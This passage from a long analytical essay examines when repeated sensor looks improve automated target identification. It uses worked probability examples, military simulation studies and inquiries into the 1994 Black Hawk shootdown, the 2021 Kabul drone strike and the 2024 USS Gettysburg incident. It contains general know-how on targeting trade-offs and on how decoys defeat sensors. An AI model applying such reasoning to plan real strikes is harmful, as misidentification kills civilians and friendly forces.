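| 60% | 64.8% | 4.8 | 12% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 9.6 | 48% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 7.2 | 72% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 0.97 | 97% |

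Extra looks add the most percentage points to the accuracy of a middling recogniser, but they remove a larger share of errors when the recogniser is already more accurate. If each error could mean firing on a friendly vehicle, going from 99% to 99.97% accuracy could matter more than going from 60% to 64.8%.

Real looks don't follow this pattern reliably, because their errors aren't independent. In the tests that Kahler and Blasch cite, combining sensors removed about half of the better sensor's errors when that sensor was right 58% of the time, but only a quarter when it was right 88% of the time. But for the varied ships, knowing the aspect angle improved the single-profile network and also nearly doubled its gain from a sequence. Better recognisers therefore don't always gain less from more looks; it depends on whether the improvement also helps the software relate one look to the next.

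Identification can also be much less accurate on unfamiliar data, which leaves more room for improvement. Shaya's network reached 99.1% accuracy on MSTAR, but only 22.8% on ATRNet-STAR vehicles in surroundings it hadn't been trained on. Showing it only the vehicle raised this to 30.8%. More views might help, but each would show the vehicle in the same unfamiliar surroundings.

A single look from a better angle can greatly improve identification when the library has gaps. In another of Shaya's tests, accuracy averaged 26% when the downward viewing angle was 45 degrees from the nearest training images, 39% at 30 degrees and 57% at 15 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time when tested at that angle. An aircraft that can change height or distance to match the angles in its library may therefore gain more from one new look than from several more at the old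 angle.

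## When does another look add nothing, or mislead?

Several more looks from the same angle can add very little, because they tend to repeat the same mistake. If a camouflage net makes a lorry resemble a howitzer in one radar image, it will probably do so again in the next image from that position. Looks are correlated when their errors tend to occur together.

### What a repeated look is worth

In the earlier worked example, the belief that an object was hostile stood at 0.80, and a look that was right 90% of the time was worth 12.4. Suppose the 0.80 already includes one "hostile" report from the same sensor, and the next look has a 50% chance of repeating that report and otherwise gives a fresh reading that is right 90% of the time.

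A hostile object then produces a second "hostile" report with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and any other object does so with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The second report therefore multiplies the odds that the object is hostile by 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, instead of the nine that an independent look would give. The correct probability that the object is hostile is 0.87, but software that assumes independent looks calculates 0.97, so it underestimates the chance of a wrongful engagement as less than 3% when it is nearly 13%.

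The expected cost after the look is 11 from engaging on a second "hostile" report and 0.8 from holding fire on a "not hostile" one. That makes 11.8, against 16 for deciding now, so the look is worth only 4.2. The table shows how this changes with the chance of a repeat:

| Chance that the second look repeats the first | Correct belief after a second "hostile" report | Belief the software calculates | Value of the look |
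|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 12.4 |
| 25% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.97 | 4.2 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0 |

When the chance of repetition is above about 76%, another look has no value, because even a second "hostile" report leaves the correct probability that the target is hostile below the break-even point of 0.833. The software would still calculate an expected gain of 12.4 from the look. If the chance of repetition is 50% and taking the look reduces the payoff by 5, the software would take it and lose 0.8 on average.

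A second look loses value only when it agrees with the first, because it may be a copy. A "not hostile" report that contradicts an earlier "hostile" one can't be a copy, so it keeps its full weight.

Switching to a different type of sensor helps if the cause of the first sensor's error doesn't also affect the second. A net that confuses radar may have little effect on an infrared camera. Even a fairly poor second sensor can then be the better choice. An independent look that is right only 70% of the time is worth 5.2 here, more than the 90% look that repeats the first result half the time.

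Long runs of agreement are especially deceptive. Suppose that either every later look copies the first or none does, with an even chance of each:

| Further "hostile" reports in a row | Correct belief | Belief the software calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.874 | 0.973 |
| 2 | 0.878 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.864 | over 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.844 | over 0.9999 |

The correct belief peaks after two further identical reports and then falls back towards 0.80, because a long run of identical reports suggests that the looks are copies of one another. If the looks were independent, a sensor that errs 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of making at least one error in ten looks at a hostile object.

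### Correlation when a system may decline to label

These calculations assume that the chance of a repeat is known. In practice someone has to estimate it from data, and Mindrup's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology shows how difficult that can be. He simulated hostile and friendly objects, split each object's measurements between two classifiers, and raised the correlation between the two sets from 0 to 0.9. The penalty was 5 for missing an enemy, 10 for calling a friend hostile, and 1 for making no declaration.

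Mindrup combined the classifiers in two main ways. One was a list of rules that turned each pair of labels into a final label, assuming the classifiers erred independently. The other was a neural network that took in both classifiers' probabilities without that assumption. In one test problem, raising the correlation to 0.9 cut the network's accuracy by about 5 to 11 percentage points and made it leave more objects unlabelled. The cost of using the rules hardly changed.

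Mindrup's claim that the rules are robust to correlation may be too strong. His formula for their expected cost multiplies the two classifiers' separate error rates, which is valid only if they err independently, so some of the apparent robustness may come from the calculation. The network declared less often, as a system should when its two sources become partly redundant.

The optimal rules did change in some cases. In the simplest problem, with 500 examples of each class and no correlation, the optimal policy in all five runs declared an object hostile only if both classifiers labeled it hostile. At a correlation of 0.9, the optimal policy in three of the five runs also declared it hostile when the first classifier labeled it "friend" and the second labeled it "hostile", so the first classifier's label made no difference.

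With only 25 examples of each class, one run at the same correlation produced a rule that declared an object hostile for three mixed pairs of labels, but not when both classifiers labelled it hostile. The rule had fitted chance patterns in the small sample. A recogniser for a rare vehicle, trained on few recordings, could easily learn a similar rule.

The thesis also describes a 1989 analysis in which Robinson and Aboutalib showed why combining labels alone is hard when the underlying data are related. For the best possible result, the second classifier's decision must take account of what the first one observed, but that information is lost when each sensor sends only a label.

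Mindrup used only simulated data and measured cost and accuracy, so his thesis doesn't show how far stated confidence exceeded actual accuracy. He also didn't test repeated looks at the same object; his "autocorrelation" was between consecutive objects in a sequence.

### A type that isn't in the library

More looks can't help the recogniser identify a type it has never learned. Suppose it can only choose between howitzer and tank, and the object is a crane lorry. The lorry fits both types badly, but at each look it fits the howitzer 1.5 times as well as the tank. Starting from even odds, ten looks raise the odds of a howitzer to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the recogniser calculates a 98% probability that the lorry is a howitzer. This can happen even when the looks are fully independent and every measurement is sound, because the lorry does resemble a howitzer more than a tank.

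An "unknown" class changes the outcome for objects that fit even the best-matching type badly enough. In SHARP, Ressler and colleagues treated a poor fit to that type as evidence for "unknown". If the lorry reaches only 30% of the howitzer's peak likelihood at each look, ten looks make "unknown" nearly 5,000 times as likely as the howitzer. At 60%, the howitzer is 58 times as likely as "unknown" after ten looks.

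The bell curve that SHARP used falls to half its peak about 1.2 standard deviations from the type's average matching error. If an unfamiliar vehicle's error stays within that distance of the howitzer's average, each look raises the system's confidence that the vehicle is a howitzer, while an error that stays outside it raises the confidence that the vehicle is unknown. With SHARP's older averaging method, the share of unknown vehicles given a library name fell over the first few looks and then began to level off.

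Designers can instead train software on examples of unfamiliar objects, but the results depend on which examples they choose. Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025), in *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection*, added a small network to a detector that drones could use to notice other aircraft. The network combines several measures of confidence to classify each detection as a known object, an unfamiliar object or background. It performed significantly worse when trained on unrelated or synthetic unfamiliar objects. An armed force would therefore need training examples that resemble the unfamiliar objects it will meet, and these are hard to obtain.

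Loukovitis and colleagues also point out that ordinary detectors often miss unfamiliar objects. Over several looks, this could do as much harm as a wrong label, because repeated misses can lead the software to treat the area as empty. Their tests scored individual detections, so they don't show how quickly such an error would build up.

A new modality helps if its library contains the missing type. If it doesn't, the two sensors may disagree, which is useful only if the software can interpret the disagreement. Suppose radar gives a tank 0.900, a lorry 0.099 and a bus 0.001, while infrared gives the bus 0.900, the lorry 0.099 and the tank 0.001. With equal starting probabilities, multiplying the two lists makes the lorry 84% likely, although each sensor gave it less than 10%. That answer is right if the object must be one of the three. If it might be something else, the disagreement is a good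 reason for the software to report "unknown".

### A decoy built for the sensor in use

A decoy is worse than an ordinary unfamiliar vehicle because it is designed to produce the wrong answer every time. Suppose an area contains 30 howitzers, 20 metal decoys and 50 lorries. The radar reports "howitzer" for 90% of the howitzers, 90% of the decoys and 10% of the lorries. An infrared camera detects a warm engine in 80% of the howitzers and lorries but in only 5% of the decoys.

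| Evidence | Howitzer | Decoy | Lorry | "Howitzer", if the software doesn't allow for decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "howitzer" report from radar | 54% | 36% | 10% | 84% |
| Two "howitzer" reports from radar | 59% | 40% | 1% | 98% |
| Two reports, then a warm engine | 94% | 4% | 2% | 98% |
| Two reports, then a cold engine | 24% | 76% | under 1% | 98% |

The second radar look all but rules out a lorry, but it leaves the ratio of howitzers to decoys at three to two, and a hundred more radar looks wouldn't change that. One infrared look nearly settles whether the target is a howitzer or a decoy, provided that the software includes decoys among the possibilities. If it includes only howitzers and lorries, finding a cold engine leaves the probability of a howitzer at 98%, because both are equally likely to have one.

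Switching to a different type of sensor helps most against decoys, but a thermal sensor loses that advantage once the decoy's builder adds a heater. When decoys are likely, the sensor manager should look for whatever is hardest to fake, such as a vehicle driving away under its own power, which is harder to imitate than a warm patch of metal.

### A second look at a different object

SHARP stores each vehicle's confidences under a track number, so Ressler and colleagues call correct association from look to look "crucial". They say a tracker can lose its vehicle when there are long gaps between looks (for instance, while the aircraft turns round), when several vehicles pass through a junction, when the view is frequently blocked, or when traffic is heavy.

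Suppose two independent "hostile" reports have raised the odds that a vehicle is hostile from 4 to 1 to 324 to 1. The vehicle then passes a civilian car at a junction, and the tracker swaps their identities. The next look correctly reports that the car is "not hostile", but this only cuts the odds to 36 to 1, which is still a 97% probability that the car is hostile. A second contrary report would bring the odds back to 4 to 1 and stop an engagement, if the system waited for it. For each extra "hostile" report before the swap, the software needs one more contrary report afterwards to correct the mistake.

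Ressler and colleagues describe growing interest in using a vehicle's apparent identity to help the tracker, so that a look resembling a T-72 is assigned to the track already labelled T-72. This can tell vehicles apart when their paths cross and position alone can't. It can also keep a wrong label in place, because the tracker may assign looks that contradict the label to some other vehicle. A safer design would use different features for tracking and identification, or at least avoid counting the same resemblance twice.

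Switching to a different type of sensor can make this failure more likely. The new sensor may find the wrong object at each handover, especially when a camera with a narrow view follows a rough radar position. A camera does help if it has kept the vehicle in view throughout, or if it can see a detail specific to that vehicle, such as damage or an unusual load.

### When an earlier belief changes the reading

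In the cases so far, the sensor's report was fixed and the software gave it the wrong weight. When people interpret images, the report itself can change because of confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for an existing belief.

Bayes' rule uses the earlier belief only once, as the starting odds, but a biased observer also uses it to judge each new piece of evidence. Suppose the odds that a vehicle is hostile are 4 to 1, and three further looks show behaviour that is equally common in hostile and harmless vehicles, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1. An observer who each time treats that behaviour as twice as likely to come from a hostile vehicle ends up at 32 to 1, almost the same odds as after one genuine "hostile" report from the 90% sensor.

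Official inquiries can help distinguish this from a lack of evidence, because they record what the people involved could see at the time. Three cases show different mixtures of the two.

### The Black Hawks, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters had found the helicopters on radar, and electronic queries had not identified them as friendly. The lead pilot flew past for a visual check and identified them as Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq operated. The Black Hawks were carrying external fuel tanks on stub wings, which made them look more like Hinds.

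The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass and radioed "tally two", meaning that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as agreement about their type, but the Air Force's investigation found that the wingman had not positively identified them.

The helicopter crews were using a different transponder code from the one assigned to that area, and the crew of a US radar aircraft, who had earlier tracked the Black Hawks as friendly, didn't warn the fighter pilots. The visual passes were supposed to make up for such gaps, but both were quick looks from a fast aircraft, and the wingman made his after hearing the word "Hind". Even his agreement would have been worth much less than an independent report. He hadn't identified the type, so the pilots were treating a single identification as two.

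Here, switching from radar and radio to eyesight didn't help. A different kind of sensor removes errors that come from the old one, but not errors caused by a resemblance that the new sensor also picks up or by the observer's expectations.

### Kabul, 2021

The Kabul strike followed much more surveillance. On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at the city's airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. Romo (2021) reported for NPR that as many as six Reaper drones had followed his car for eight hours, and that US forces had collected more than 60 pieces of intelligence that they took as signs of an imminent attack.

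Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and concluded that it resulted from "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). His full report is classified. US Central Command never completed a separate investigation, but the military released 66 redacted pages of it after a lawsuit, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). The public record therefore covers the analysts' conclusions well but gives little detail about exactly what each of them saw.

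Said thought the analysts had a reasonable starting point, since intelligence had linked the Corolla to particular locations, and that confirmation bias set in afterwards, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. From then on, the analysts read ordinary actions as preparations for an attack. When Ahmadi "carefully loaded" a package into the boot, they judged from its size and the way he handled it that it was explosives, according to Central Command documents quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*. The careful handling didn't show that the package was explosives, since people also load laptops and water carefully.

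Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* also questions the first clue. The analysts were watching for a Corolla, Afghanistan's most common car, at a compound that had been misidentified as an Islamic State one. They reportedly saw Ahmadi receive a laptop bag, which matched intelligence about the airport bombing, and mistook his water containers for explosives.

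A match to the car's description can prove little. Suppose one car in ten in a city is a white Corolla, and the attacker certainly has one. A match multiplies the odds that a car is the attacker's by ten, but in a city of 100,000 cars it still leaves 10,000 candidates. The later clues were weak for the same reason, and they weren't independent. Once the analysts believed that the first stop was an Islamic State compound, everything Ahmadi did afterwards looked more suspicious, so sixty pieces of intelligence that depended on that belief could all be wrong together.

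Missing evidence was part of the problem. Said noted that no intelligence from the ground was available, and a source on the street might have recognised an aid worker. But he also said the strike cell, the team that ordered the strike, "had the same data" he later studied for weeks, and had to absorb it within hours. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports his finding that signs of a child were visible shortly before the strike. Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that Said faulted the interpretation of the intelligence.

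A seventh drone would have added little, because its video would have gone to people who already had an explanation for what it showed. Romo recounts that after the strike, Central Command first announced that large secondary explosions showed the car had held "a substantial amount of explosive material". Even the look at the aftermath seemed to confirm the mistake. An analyst who hadn't been told why the car was under suspicion might have provided a more independent look than another sensor could.

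### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the Gettysburg case, much more of the evidence was missing. In December 2024 the US cruiser was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. It fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed the first jet after its crew had ejected. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the ship had also targeted a third jet but had not fired at it.

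The ship had several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, but most were working badly. Link 16, the data network on which friendly forces share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe equipment had intermittent faults, including out-of-date returns on the display. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

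These nominally separate sources failed together that night. The watch team didn't know the identification equipment was down, and they believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Marine Corps Times reports that the investigation described an "expectation and false belief" that both the network and the identification equipment were working. The jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew came to identify the first as an anti-ship cruise missile.

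In the earlier air-combat example, an unanswered query cut the probability that an aircraft was friendly from 0.50 to 0.05. That drop assumes the equipment works. If the equipment has failed, no aircraft answers, and the probability should stay at 0.50. If there is a one-in-five chance that it has failed, a friendly aircraft fails to answer 24% of the time instead of 5%, and the probability should fall only to 0.19.

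Repeating the query doesn't solve this. An operator who trusts the equipment and treats the queries as independent would calculate a belief of 0.0025 after two unanswered queries. But if there is a one-in-five chance of a lasting fault, the correct belief never falls below 0.17, however many queries go unanswered.

The crew did have some evidence that the aircraft were friendly. The Washington Times (2025) cites the report's finding that "multiple data points" should have indicated this, and TWZ quotes the report's judgement that the decision to fire was wrong given "the totality of information available" to the captain. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, yet the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Expectation clearly played a part, but this is a less pure example than Kabul because the crew's expectations also concerned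 the state of the ship's own equipment.

The Navy's explanation puts more weight on people than on sensors. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for crew members firmly challenging a mistaken decision. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. These explanations fit with the technical one, since a crew that had trained more with the carrier's aircraft would have had more chances to notice that friendly jets weren't showing up properly.

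In such a case, the most useful extra look may be at something other than the unidentified aircraft, such as an aircraft already known to be friendly. In the example, if the operator queries the known friendly aircraft and it doesn't answer, the chance that the equipment is dead rises from 20% to 83%, and the chance that the unidentified aircraft is friendly rises from 19% to 46%.

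## What is lost while the system looks again?

Even a sound, independent look at the right object takes time. Meanwhile the object may leave or attack, and the sensor can't search anywhere else.

### Where the time goes

The latency of a look is the time between the first uncertain result and a usable decision. It can be less than a second or more than a day, depending on the steps involved. The system may have to point a sensor, move the platform or wait for another platform to pass, collect and process the data, and send the result to whoever decides.

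Pointing the sensor is usually the quickest part of taking another look. A radar with an electronically steered beam can return to an object almost instantly, while a camera on the same aircraft needs a few seconds to turn.

Going back for another look can take minutes, even over short distances. In *Autonomous Aerial Search and Revisit Behavior for Communication Limited Environments*, Cui, Shastry and colleagues flew two small drones over about 40 hectares in Maryland, where they had set out five mannequins in army uniform and one live person. The drones surveyed the area in 5.83 minutes, then took another 3.67 minutes to revisit the suspected objects, flying lower and more slowly. They spent 2.5 of those minutes at the objects and the rest mostly in transit. The reported total of about 9.5 minutes covers only the two flights. An operator redrew the route between them to keep the drones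 inside the permitted area, so the full delay was probably longer.

A satellite can't turn back, so the system has to wait for the next pass. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, the imaging company Vantor can return to a high-priority place 15 times a day. If those passes were evenly spaced, one would come every 96 minutes and the average wait would be 48 minutes. HawkEye 360, whose satellites locate radio transmissions, revisits most places about once an hour.

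The customer may also have to book another look in advance. ICEYE's *Is Tactical Access right for your organization?* describes a service in which customers reserve radar-satellite passes up to 14 days ahead and can change the details until 40 minutes before the satellite arrives. If the recogniser's identification becomes uncertain only half an hour before a pass, it may be too late to use that pass.

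Delivering an image can take longer than waiting for the satellite to take it. Vantor's *Real-time Geospatial Intelligence* (2026) puts the usual delivery delay at 90 minutes or more for customers without their own ground station. The satellite may not pass a ground antenna for hours, and the data then take another 15 to 30 minutes to reach a central facility, where urgent images queue with all the others. Vantor cut the delay to between 11 and 15 minutes in early tests by processing the data where they are received and giving urgent images their own computers.

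For radar satellites, ICEYE's *Beyond the Echo* sets a target wait of 15 minutes. Processing takes under five minutes in the fastest modes, which reduce image quality somewhat, and automatic recognition takes seconds. Faster recognition software would therefore hardly shorten the wait.

These are the companies' own figures, and companies don't all measure to the same endpoint. ICEYE counts the time to a decision, while Vantor notes that some providers count only until the image reaches a storage server. The US Space Force supplied commercial satellite data to troops leaving Niger in 2024, and its best time from collection to delivery was 1.5 hours, according to the trade publication Payload. A supplier can also hold images back. Scientific American reports that Planet Labs announced a 14-day delay on images of some areas of the Middle East during the 2026 war with Iran.

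Mine hunting is slower still. The magazine Seapower quotes a US Navy official who described a 20-hour sonar mission followed by 20 hours of analysis. If analysts go through the recordings in order, they first assess each contact about 20 hours after the sonar recorded it, before anyone plans a return visit. The official wanted vehicles to send data back during the mission so that analysis could start earlier.

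### Objects that leave

In the running example, where the belief that an object is hostile is 0.80, a look that is right 90% of the time lowers the expected cost from 16 to 3.6 and is therefore worth 12.4. That calculation treated the look as instant. Suppose instead that it takes two minutes, and that objects of either kind stay for ten minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that the object leaves during the look is

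1 − e^(−2/10) = 0.18

If it leaves, the system can't engage it, and the expected cost is 16, the same as for holding fire at once. The average cost of looking first is therefore 0.82 × 3.6 + 0.18 × 16, or about 5.8, and the look's value falls from 12.4 to about 10.2. Longer delays reduce it further:

| Delay | Example | Chance that the object has left | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Turning a camera (assumed time) | 2% | 12.2 |
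| 2 minutes | The example above | 18% | 10.2 |
| 3.7 minutes | The Maryland drones' second flight | 31% | 8.6 |
| 15 minutes | Fast delivery of a satellite image | 78% | 2.8 |
| 90 minutes | Usual delivery of a satellite image | over 99.9% | under 0.01 |

Speed can matter more than accuracy. An immediate look that is right 70% of the time is worth 5.2, more than one that is right 90% of the time but takes longer than 8.7 minutes.

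The loss depends on the delay relative to how long the object usually stays. If a dug-in howitzer stays for three days on average, a 90-minute delay reduces the look's value by only 2%.

The table also assumes that the system knows when the object has gone. If a vehicle drives off before a satellite passes, the image shows an empty field, but if it drives off while the image is on its way to the user, the image shows a vehicle that is no longer there. A commander who trusts that image may fire at an empty field, or at another vehicle that has since parked there.

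### When the alternative is to engage at once

In the table, delay reduces the value of another look towards zero but never below it. Without the look, the system would have held fire, so the outcome is no worse if the object leaves during the delay. If the system would otherwise have engaged, the value can fall below zero.

Suppose the belief is 0.90 instead of 0.80, with the same costs. Engaging now has an expected cost of 10 and holding fire has one of 18, so the system would engage without another look. An instant look lowers the expected cost by 7.2, to 2.8. But if the object leaves during the look, the system can no longer engage and the expected cost is 18. Looking first is no better than engaging at once when the chance of the object leaving reaches 47%, which corresponds to a delay of 6.4 minutes. With a ten-minute delay, the expected cost of looking first is 2.4 higher than that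 of engaging at once.

Delay matters far more in self-defence. Suppose the belief is again 0.80, but the object may be about to attack, and a missed threat costs 200 instead of 20:

| Choice | Cost of engaging harmless objects | Cost of missed threats | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage now | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Hold fire now | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Look first, and engage only after a "hostile" report | 2 | 16 | 18 |

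Looking first saves only 2, provided that nothing happens during the look. Let s be the chance that a hostile object strikes successfully before the look is finished. The expected cost then rises by

0.8 × 0.9 × 200 × s = 144s

The 0.8 is the chance that the object is hostile, and the 0.9 is the chance that the look would have identified it correctly. If the look had misidentified it, the system would have held fire and suffered the loss anyway. The added expected loss cancels the saving when s reaches 2 / 144, or 1.4%.

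If a hostile object takes ten minutes on average to strike successfully, and is equally likely to do so at any moment, the look has to finish within about eight seconds. A two-minute look would raise the expected loss from 20 to 44. Waiting for an operator's reply would use up the same time, and any added danger to the aircraft taking the look would increase the loss further.

However, this argument for shooting first depends heavily on the belief of 0.80. Suppose the correct probability is 0.50, perhaps because several earlier reports repeated the same error. Engaging at once then has an expected loss of 50, compared with 15 for looking first. The chance of a successful strike would have to reach 39% to cancel that 35-point advantage. Software that overestimates the threat will therefore skip a look when it would help most. People can make the same mistake, as the crew of the Gettysburg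 did when they mistook a returning jet for an anti-ship missile.

### Search time forgone

Checking one object also takes time away from the search, as in Dougherty's calculation in the first section. In Maryland, the return visits took 39% of the flying time. The first survey found three of the six people and mannequins, and the return visits found no more. Of the three it missed, two were in a meadow close in colour to their uniforms and one was lying down. A second survey might have found them, although the same software could also have missed them again. Cui and colleagues judge the return visits effective because the visits gathered more data on each object, but they don't report how many identifications the extra data corrected.

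The loss is greatest when there are several places to check and little time. *Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions* (Berman, 2006) models a pickup-mounted rocket launcher that has just fired and will reach a hiding place in about three minutes. It could be on any of five routes. An armed drone with four missiles checks the routes one by one, and its operator classifies more accurately with more viewing time.

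| Plan | Chance of destroying the launcher | Missiles fired, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Look for up to 60 seconds on each of four routes | 61% | 1.8 |
| Look for up to 43 seconds on each of five routes | 72% | 2.4 |
| Fire at one object on each of four routes without classifying it | 64% | 4 |

Firing without classification had a slightly higher success rate than taking 60-second looks. Both plans cover four routes, but the operator who looks first sometimes passes over the launcher by mistake. On average, 3.2 of the four unclassified shots would be fired at something other than the launcher, such as a farm vehicle. The success rate doesn't include the harm from these shots, although Berman notes that looking first may reduce such harm.

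The 43-second plan seems best, but its estimated success rate is probably too high because the mission is expected to last exactly three minutes and the model keeps the launcher available even if the mission runs longer. With 27-second looks, a better sensor that raised the operator's best possible accuracy from 90% to 97% increased the chance of success only from 66% to 70%, because time was the main limit.

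Berman's other scenario had eight suspected air defence vehicles, six of them real, and a limit of 45 minutes. With eight missiles, firing one at each vehicle destroyed 80% of the real ones, compared with 75% when the operator first looked for up to two minutes. With four missiles, firing without classification destroyed 40%, and looking first did better even though the time limit was shorter. Saving ammunition can therefore be enough to justify the time a look takes.

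In *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Dunkel (2002) simulated this trade-off between ammunition and search time with eight flying munitions that searched for stationary targets. Each munition could attack only once, with a 50% chance of a kill. When it passed over a false target, it had a 20% chance of mistaking it for a real one.

In one version, each munition acted on its own classification. In another, called cooperative classification, one or more munitions had to pass repeatedly over a suspected target until their combined confidence reached a threshold. They didn't return to objects they had already dismissed. The table's false-target attack rate is the number of false targets per square kilometre multiplied by the 20% chance of mistaking one for a real target.

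| False-target attack rate per km² | Kills, acting alone | Kills, cooperative classification | False targets attacked, acting alone | False targets attacked, cooperative classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | 1.89 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.79 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.85 | 2.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 3.72 | 0.41 |

With no false targets, the extra passes only took time away from the search and reduced kills by 9%. Above a false-target rate of about 0.005, or one per 40 square kilometres, they increased kills because fewer munitions were wasted. The exact rate at which they start to increase kills is uncertain, because the differences in kills are small compared with the standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 between runs. The fall in false attacks is much clearer. At 0.005, cooperative classification reduced false attacks by 1.13 and kills by 0.03. If a false target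 could be a civilian lorry, the extra passes would be worth making at that rate even though they didn't increase kills.

Dunkel also tried letting munitions attack targets that others had found, without requiring repeated passes. One munition's mistake could draw several others into the attack. At a rate of 0.02, the best setting under Dunkel's scoring was to attack nothing.

The simulation probably overstates the benefit of looking again. Each pass drew a new label at random, regardless of viewing angle, so an object that one munition misidentified was no more likely to be misidentified by the next. The targets also never moved, and Dunkel warns that most enemies "do not stand still and wait for us to shoot them". In the first set of runs, the extra passes didn't increase kills. Dunkel then changed the scoring and how munitions chose between searching and attacking, so the result may depend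 on those changes.

*Learning Which Side to Scan* (2024), a study of underwater sonar surveys, accounts for time by dividing the share of targets correctly identified by the hours the survey takes. A survey that identifies 60% of targets in two hours scores 0.30, while one that identifies 90% in four hours scores 0.225. A single pass was the fastest method in the study but had poor accuracy. One method that planned extra views was right 90.9% of the time, but it used more than twice as many views as the study's own planner and scored lower on this measure.

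A team can also divide the work. *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (2019) describes three underwater vehicles searching for mines. After they find suspicious objects, one vehicle revisits the objects while the other two continue searching on new paths. The time needed for the return visits determines when all three next meet to exchange data.

Another way to save time is to postpone the return visits and group them. Crewed minehunting ships follow up each contact in turn, but Warakagoda, Geilhufe and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-phase performance evaluation for modern minehunting systems*, explain that newer unmanned systems survey a whole segment of the area before going back to identify contacts. This can reduce travel, but contacts found early in the survey wait longer. The delay matters little for mines, but Berman's rocket launcher would have reached its hiding place before the survey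 was finished.

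## What does another look reveal to an opponent?

A radar pulse that reaches a vehicle also reaches any receiver on board, so the crew can learn from a second look that someone is interested in them. Exposure is the added chance that an opponent detects or attacks the sensing platform because it looked again. Like delay, it should be weighed against the benefit of the look.

### How a look gives the platform away

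Another look reveals a sensor most directly through the energy it emits. A radar's energy travels to the object and back, but a receiver on the object picks it up after one leg. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, while the signal at the receiver weakens only with the square. To double its detection range, a radar needs 16 times the power, which quadruples the distance at which a given receiver can pick it up. Active sonar has a similar imbalance. Designers can partly hide a radar signal by spreading it over time and frequency, but a longer look still emits more energy.

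Even a platform that emits nothing is more exposed when it moves closer or stays in view longer. If defenders have a 1% chance per minute of noticing an aircraft, a ten-minute look gives them a nearly 10% chance.

A drone's camera is passive, but the drone usually sends its pictures by radio. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study based on visits to Ukrainian units and interviews with their staff, reports that intercepted video from enemy drones reveals what the enemy is targeting. An opponent who intercepts the video from a second look can therefore see what the drone is examining.

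An opponent who notices a look can make the next one less useful without attacking anyone. *Optimal Policies Search for Sensor Management* (2009) uses the term "smart target" for a target that changes how it moves or senses when it detects that a sensor is examining it. For example, a howitzer crew that detects a radar might drive under trees, making the next look worse than predicted.

### Emitting less to detect more

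Bache (2013), in *The Passive and Active Periods for the Intermittent Use*, calculates what a ship hunting a submarine loses by revealing itself with active sonar. In the example, the ship travels at 20 knots and detects the submarine within 4 nautical miles. The submarine travels at 9 knots and hears the sonar at 8 miles, but notices the ship only at 4.5 miles when the sonar is off.

When the ship keeps its sonar on, the submarine turns away at 8 miles. The ship catches it only if it starts within a strip 0.91 miles wide, where the submarine is too slow to get clear. When the sonar is off, submarines come within 4.5 miles without reacting, and if the ship then switches the sonar on, the strip is 5.29 miles wide. The ship detects nothing while the sonar is off, so Bache looks for the pattern of silence and sonar that gives the widest strip on average. The best pattern is about 19 minutes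 of silence followed by 11 minutes of sonar, with an average width of 1.16 miles, 27% more than continuous use.

The gain depends on the ranges. If the submarine could hear the sonar at 9 miles and fled in the best direction, the ship would never catch it with continuous sonar and would have to go silent at times to have any chance. The model also uses sharp cutoffs for detection range and a submarine that only runs away, whereas a real one might fire a torpedo.

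Bache's result concerns first detection and doesn't apply directly to a second look, because a submarine that has heard one burst of sonar is already alert. But it suggests using passive sensors to get as close as possible before emitting, so that the first active look is good enough to identify the object.

### Putting exposure into the value of a look

The rule from decision theory needs only one more term:

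net value = value of the look − (added chance of losing the platform × cost of losing it)

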